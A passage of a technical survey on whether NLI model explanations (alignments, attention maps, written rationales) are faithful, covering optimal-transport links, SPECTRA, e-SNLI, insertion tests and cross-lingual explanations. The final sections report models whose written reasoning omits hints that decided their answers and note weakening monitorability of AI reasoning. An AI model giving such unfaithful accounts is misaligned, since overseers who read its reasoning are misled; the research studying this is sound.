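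The exact solution changes abruptly when the costs change, which makes training difficult. The model therefore approximates it with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix. On a dataset of forum posts, training took 3.3 times as long as with attention, and prediction took 1.6 times as long.

The table gives the results on e-SNLI. Active links are those above a small threshold. The last column compares the words in these links with the human highlights.

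| Model | Accuracy, all weights | Accuracy, active links only | Words in active links | F1 with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 82.1% | 76.3% | 37.9% | 32.2 |
| Attention with a sparse softmax | 75.0% | 63.5% | 12.5% | 17.2 |
| Transport, at most one link per word | – | 82.4% | 69.1% | 34.6 |
| Transport, 4 links | – | 81.4% | 38.7% | 35.4 |
| Transport, 3 links | – | 81.3% | 29.6% | 39.8 |
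| Transport, 2 links | – | 81.3% | 21.6% | 27.8 |

Attention's accuracy fell 5.8 points when the weak links were removed, but it had not been trained to work without them. A fairer baseline is its full accuracy of 82.1%, and the model restricted to two links scored 0.8 points below that. On news articles, where the items are sentences, the model with six links ranked a related article first in 96.6% of cases, compared with 96.3% for ordinary attention, which used an average of 637 links.

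### SPECTRA: a budget for alignments

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, built the restriction into a model based on ESIM. It computes the usual similarity scores $s_{ij}$ but replaces the softmax with a small optimisation problem. The link strengths $z_{ij}$, each between 0 and 1, maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, z_{ij} - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}^2$$

subject to constraints that the designer chooses. One version allows each word at most one link. Another adds a budget $B$ for the total, set to 4 for SNLI and 6 for MultiNLI.

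The budget produces exact zeros because it works like a threshold. If it is the only constraint, the link strengths are found by subtracting the same number from every score, then setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. For scores of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and a budget of 2, that number is 1.25, and the link strengths are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A softmax would give 0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. After training, the model multiplies the scores by 1,000 before this step, which changes the strengths in this example to 1, 1, 0 and 0.

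In the standard design, as in ESIM, each word's own vector also goes on to the later layers, whether or not the word has a link. Those layers receive both full sentences as well as the links, so readers can learn little from a short list of links about what the model could use. Guerreiro and Martins therefore also tested a version they call faithful, in which the premise can affect the label only through its links. The table gives F1 scores.

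| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ordinary attention | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| At most one link per word, standard | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Budget of 4 or 6 links, standard | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| At most one link per word, "faithful" | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Budget of 4 or 6 links, "faithful" | 0.82 | 0.68 |

In the standard version, sparsity barely lowers accuracy, as expected if the unlinked words still reach the rest of the model. Accuracy drops when they don't, and it drops more on MultiNLI, where premises are about 50% longer. Jiang and colleagues' objection therefore holds mainly for the models whose links one would most want to read as an explanation. SPECTRA also takes about twice as long to train as ESIM.

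### Are these models faithful by construction?

Swanson and colleagues argue that their predictions are faithful to the alignment because the model uses only the selected items. This argument is most convincing for their document rankings, where the model encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains nothing from its neighbours, and the final score is the total cost of the links. The cost of a link therefore shows exactly how much it added to the score, though not why the encoder placed the two sentences close together.

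For e-SNLI, the claim is much weaker. The items are words, and a recurrent network processes the whole sentence before the model selects any of them. The vector at "man" can therefore include information from "runs outside", and a link to "man" can pass all of it to the classifier. The results are consistent with this. When Swanson and colleagues reduced the number of links from three to two, agreement with the human highlights fell from 39.8 to 27.8, but accuracy stayed at 81.3%. If the model had depended only on the linked words, losing that many relevant ones should have lowered its accuracy.

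One could test this by deleting all unlinked words before encoding the text. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the selected vectors had carried information from the deleted words, though the unnatural input could also contribute. Encoding each word without context, as the basic decomposable attention model does, would avoid the problem but ignore word order.

SPECTRA's "faithful" version has the same weakness, since it also uses a recurrent encoder. A second weakness is that it restricts only the premise. The classifier still receives every hypothesis word, so the model can rely on shortcuts in the hypothesis. If a prediction rested on "sleeping" alone, the model would still produce four links that had nothing to do with the prediction. Researchers also use the word "faithful" inconsistently. Guerreiro and Martins list the transport models of Swanson and colleagues as not faithful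 because these models combine the aligned information with the encoded premise.

Even when the links are all a model has to work from, they do not determine the label. Guerreiro and Martins trained one SPECTRA model on MultiNLI and another on the same data plus 30,000 examples in the style of HANS. On the HANS pairs without entailment, the first model's accuracy was at most 1.2% for each of the three shortcuts, and the second's was at least 99.9%. Yet the two models selected similar links, which still matched words as the shortcuts would suggest. Guerreiro and Martins conclude that the extra training changed how the model uses the links, not which ones it selects. But they compared the links by looking at examples, and the extra training may also have changed what the linked vectors contain. In either case, a reader who saw only the links could not have told which model would predict entailment.

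## Explanations that the model writes in words

The two SPECTRA models selected similar links and made opposite predictions from them, because a link doesn't show how two words are related. A model can state that relation in a sentence. For the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" and the hypothesis "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", it could output "contradiction" and add "A kid cannot nap and play at the same time".

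Camburu and colleagues argue for written explanations using an example in which a method highlights the words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". Readers can't tell from these words whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. They also can't tell whether it paired "woman" with "person". A co-attention map could show the pairing, but not which of the two statements the model learned.

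### The first models trained on e-SNLI

e-SNLI has one written explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women". They also searched for empty ones that merely joined the premise to the hypothesis with a phrase like "implies", and had annotators redo the 11% that matched.

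They then trained three models that read the sentences with a BiLSTM and write explanations with an LSTM. The first predicts a label and then writes an explanation for it. The other two write the explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

| Model | Label accuracy on SNLI | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first, without attention | 81.6% | 49.8% |
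| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the label-first model, the percentage covers the 80 pairs it labelled correctly. The same network without explanations also had an accuracy of 84.0%, so writing explanations hardly lowered the label-first model's accuracy. The order of the two steps may not be the only reason the other two models wrote better explanations. Camburu and colleagues chose the version of the label-first model with the best label accuracy, but for the other two they chose the versions that best predicted the human explanations.

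An incorrect explanation can still be faithful. For a premise about a doctor looking through medical manuals and a hypothesis about a man eating, one model predicted contradiction and wrote that one can't look and eat at the same time. This is false, so the explanation scored zero. But if the model had learned to treat looking and eating as incompatible, the explanation would accurately describe its mistake.

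To test whether shortcuts help with explanations, Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write them from the hypothesis alone. About 7 of the first 100 were correct, whereas a label classifier with the same input got 66 right. They conclude that it is much harder to produce a correct explanation from spurious cues than a correct label. However, a label-first model could still predict contradiction because of "nap" and then use both sentences to write a sensible reason. When Camburu and colleagues applied the label-first model to MultiNLI without further training, it labelled 57% of the pairs correctly, but only 1.9% of the explanations they checked for correctly labelled pairs were right.

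### Explaining before or after choosing the label

A model that predicts the label from the explanation alone seems faithful by design, because the label can't depend on anything else. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared such a pipeline with a joint model that outputs the label and the explanation together. They built the joint model from T5-Base, a text-to-text transformer with 220 million parameters, and the pipeline from two copies of it.

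On e-SNLI, the joint model's accuracy was 90.81%, close to the 90.95% of a T5 model that gives no explanation. The pipeline reached 89.11%. The joint model's lead over the pipeline was much larger on CoS-E, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. There the joint model scored 64.8% and the pipeline 53.5%.

Part of the problem is that an explanation often leaves out information from the input. Given only human-written explanations, the label predictor scored 84.8% on CoS-E, and 90.4% when it was also given the question. On e-SNLI, adding the sentence pair raised the score by only about one percentage point, probably because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

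The pipeline's first network also has to select, implicitly, which label its explanation will support, and the pipeline doesn't explain that selection. A network that had learned the "nap" shortcut could write a reason for contradiction, and the second network would then base its label on that reason. The wording may also encode the label, as the attention weights did in the experiment of Bai and colleagues. Camburu and colleagues found that "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." recurred in explanations for neutral pairs and "implies" in those for entailment. Their classifier predicted 96.8% of the SNLI labels from human explanations alone, and it may have relied partly on such phrases.

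### Do the label and the explanation depend on the same things?

A joint model has the opposite weakness, because it could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations by separate means. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for a connection between a model's predictions and its explanations.

The first, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the word vectors and checks whether the labels and explanations deteriorate at the same noise level. To measure an explanation's quality automatically, they used the accuracy gained by adding it to the input:

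$$\text{quality} = \text{accuracy}(\text{input and explanation}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{input alone})$$

On e-SNLI without noise, the score was 7.8 points for human explanations and −0.9 for the joint model's explanations. A score can be negative because when a model predicts the wrong label, its explanation also tends to support that label. As the noise increased, both outputs were stable at first and then degraded at similar noise levels.

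The second test, feature importance agreement, uses gradients to find the input words that matter most to one output, either the label or the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the top 10, 20 or 30% of these words throughout the dataset, trained a new model on the masked text and measured the damage to the other output. In both directions, masking the important words did more damage than masking random words.

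The T5 models passed both tests, but two unconnected processes might also pass. Strong noise made the models produce strings of repeated words, so it would probably ruin any two outputs of the same network at the same time. The words "playing" and "nap" are useful both for labelling the pair and for writing about it, so many of the same words should be important even in two separately trained networks. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they tested as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The tests also measure averages over a dataset, so they can't identify which explanations are unfaithful.

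### Inserting a word that changes the label

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that works on single examples. It inserts words into the input until the predicted label changes, then checks whether the new explanation mentions those words.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicts neutral. When "suit" in the hypothesis becomes "blue suit", the model reasonably predicts contradiction, but its explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the label.

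Atanasova and colleagues tested four types of T5 model on e-SNLI. The types differed in whether one network or two produced the label and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a given label. For 61 to 67% of the test pairs, they found an insertion that changed the label, and in roughly half of those cases the explanation didn't mention it. No type was consistently more faithful than the others. The test assumes that the inserted word is the reason for the change. They acknowledge that it could instead shift the model's focus to other words, but they expect this to be rare.

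Their other test resembles a sufficiency test. It turns the explanation into a new sentence pair and checks whether the model gives the same label. One model labeled a pair neutral with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". For the new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted entailment. The conversion was possible for 39 to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs, and the label changed in 17 to 24% of those.

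A model can pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, therefore also count how often explanations mention insertions that did not change the label. Let $t$ be the share of label-changing insertions that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other insertions they mention, and $k$ the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. The correlation between changing the label and appearing in the explanation is

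$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\big((1-t)k+(1-f)\big)}}$$

If $t$ is 0.8, $f$ is 0.2 and both kinds of insertion are equally common, $\phi$ is 0.60. If only one insertion changes the label for every ten that don't, $\phi$ falls to 0.40, although the explanations are just as selective. To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues also ask for shorter and longer explanations and compute the area under the resulting ROC curve.

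They tested 75 language models with up to 72 billion parameters, and larger, more capable models consistently gave more faithful explanations on every measure. But even large models sometimes give unfaithful ones. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% for a premise about an older man sweeping the ground near a building and the hypothesis "An older man is outdoors". When the word "greyish" was added before "building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. It explained only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention the added word.

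*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend for explanations in which the model edits the input so that its own label should change. On e-SNLI, the share of edits that did change the label rose with model size, from 20% to 89% for LLaMA models and from 51% to 94% for Qwen models. This is useful evidence that larger models can predict their own behaviour. However, a model can usually succeed by writing an obvious contradiction, which requires no information about what produced the original label.

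The benefit of size may not extend to explanations that imitate people. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compared the words in human explanations for ANLI pairs with the words that most influenced the models, as measured by integrated gradients. After subtracting the correlation for mismatched explanations, the correlation was 0.21 for BERT-base and 0.18 for BERT-large, and 0.11 for RoBERTa-base and 0.04 for RoBERTa-large. These figures may understate the agreement because exact word matching misses synonyms, but they are low enough to call for caution about models trained to explain themselves as an annotator would.

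### Explanations in another language

The language of an explanation can also affect the evidence a model gives. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on NLI, fact-checking and hate-speech detection. The models received text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali and had to output a label, one to three passages copied from the text, and a short explanation. When the text was not in English, the explanation was either in the same language as the text or in English.

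To measure plausibility on e-SNLI, Banerjee and colleagues compared the copied passages with the human explanations. They translated each explanation, looked for exact matches between its words and the input, and computed the F1 score between the matching words and the copied passages. In English, 72% of the explanation's words had a match, but in Arabic, where word forms vary more, only 47% did. The matching rules are not entirely clear. A match is supposed to have at least two consecutive words, but in the published English example the single word "umbrella" counts as a match, and so does "raining", although the explanation contains only "rain".

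To measure faithfulness, they masked words and used the predicted labels to compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the copied passages. They followed Sun and colleagues in this, so higher values are better for both measures. The table gives Qwen's results on e-SNLI when the explanation switches from the input language to English.

| Input language | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
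|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Hindi | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.47 |
| Arabic | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.51 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations often look more plausible but are less faithful. When the model explained in English, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and agreement with people rose in 16. Accuracy changed by less than one point. In a Hindi example, the model cited both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella" when explaining in Hindi, and masking them changed the label. When explaining in English, it cited only "it was raining", and masking that phrase did not change the label.

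The two measures conflict, however, because the rise in sufficiency favours the English explanations. A simpler reading is that the instruction to explain in English makes the label less sensitive to missing words. Masking any passage would then change the label less often, which would lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency whichever passages the model cites. Scores for random passages would help to separate the two readings, but the main results include none. Both tests apply only to the copied passages, so the written explanation is untested.

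### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the nap pair, a model might write that the kid is awake in one sentence and asleep in the other, then answer "contradiction". Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether such text describes how the model reaches its answer from whether the answer causally depends on the text. An explanation written after the answer can describe how the model reached it, but the answer can't causally depend on that explanation.

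Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it. If the model gives the same answer after a decisive step has been reversed, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, and finds that the reasoning's effect on the answer varies with the difficulty of the task. This matters for NLI because current models may be able to label short caption pairs without written reasoning. If so, the reasoning could be sensible and still have little effect on the label.

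Other experiments put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. According to earlier work cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models trained to reason acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, although they are more faithful than models without this training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, since an incomplete account may still describe steps that the model used. But if the hint decided the answer, an account that omits it leaves out the main reason for that answer.

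The question also matters beyond NLI because people use visible reasoning to supervise AI agents. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties this oversight depends on are weakening.

### One pair, two kinds of explanation

As the nap pair shows, an attention map has to be read and tested differently from a written explanation. The table is based on a hypothetical co-attention model that links "playing" with "nap" and a hypothetical language model that writes the sentence from the start of this section.

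| | Attention map | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader sees | Dark cells at "playing" and "nap", "kid" and "kid", "garden" and "garden" | "A kid cannot nap and play at the same time" |
| Why the words matter | The reader has to infer it | The sentence states it |
| Connection with the model | The weights are part of the computation | The sentence is an extra output, unless the model writes it before the label |
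| Suitable test | Mask the cell for "playing" and "nap" and measure the change in the label scores | Insert words that change the label and check whether the explanation mentions them |
| Additional test if the text comes first | None | Change the text and check whether the label changes |

Suppose both models predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "nap". Masking the cell would barely change the first model's scores, which would show that its prediction didn't depend on the alignment. The second model could pass the insertion test, because inserting "taking a nap" into the hypothesis "A kid is in the garden" would change the label to contradiction, and the explanation would mention the nap. The explanation would still be misleading, because playing had nothing to do with the prediction. Changing the premise to "A kid is asleep in the garden" would expose the shortcut in both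 models, since they would still predict contradiction.
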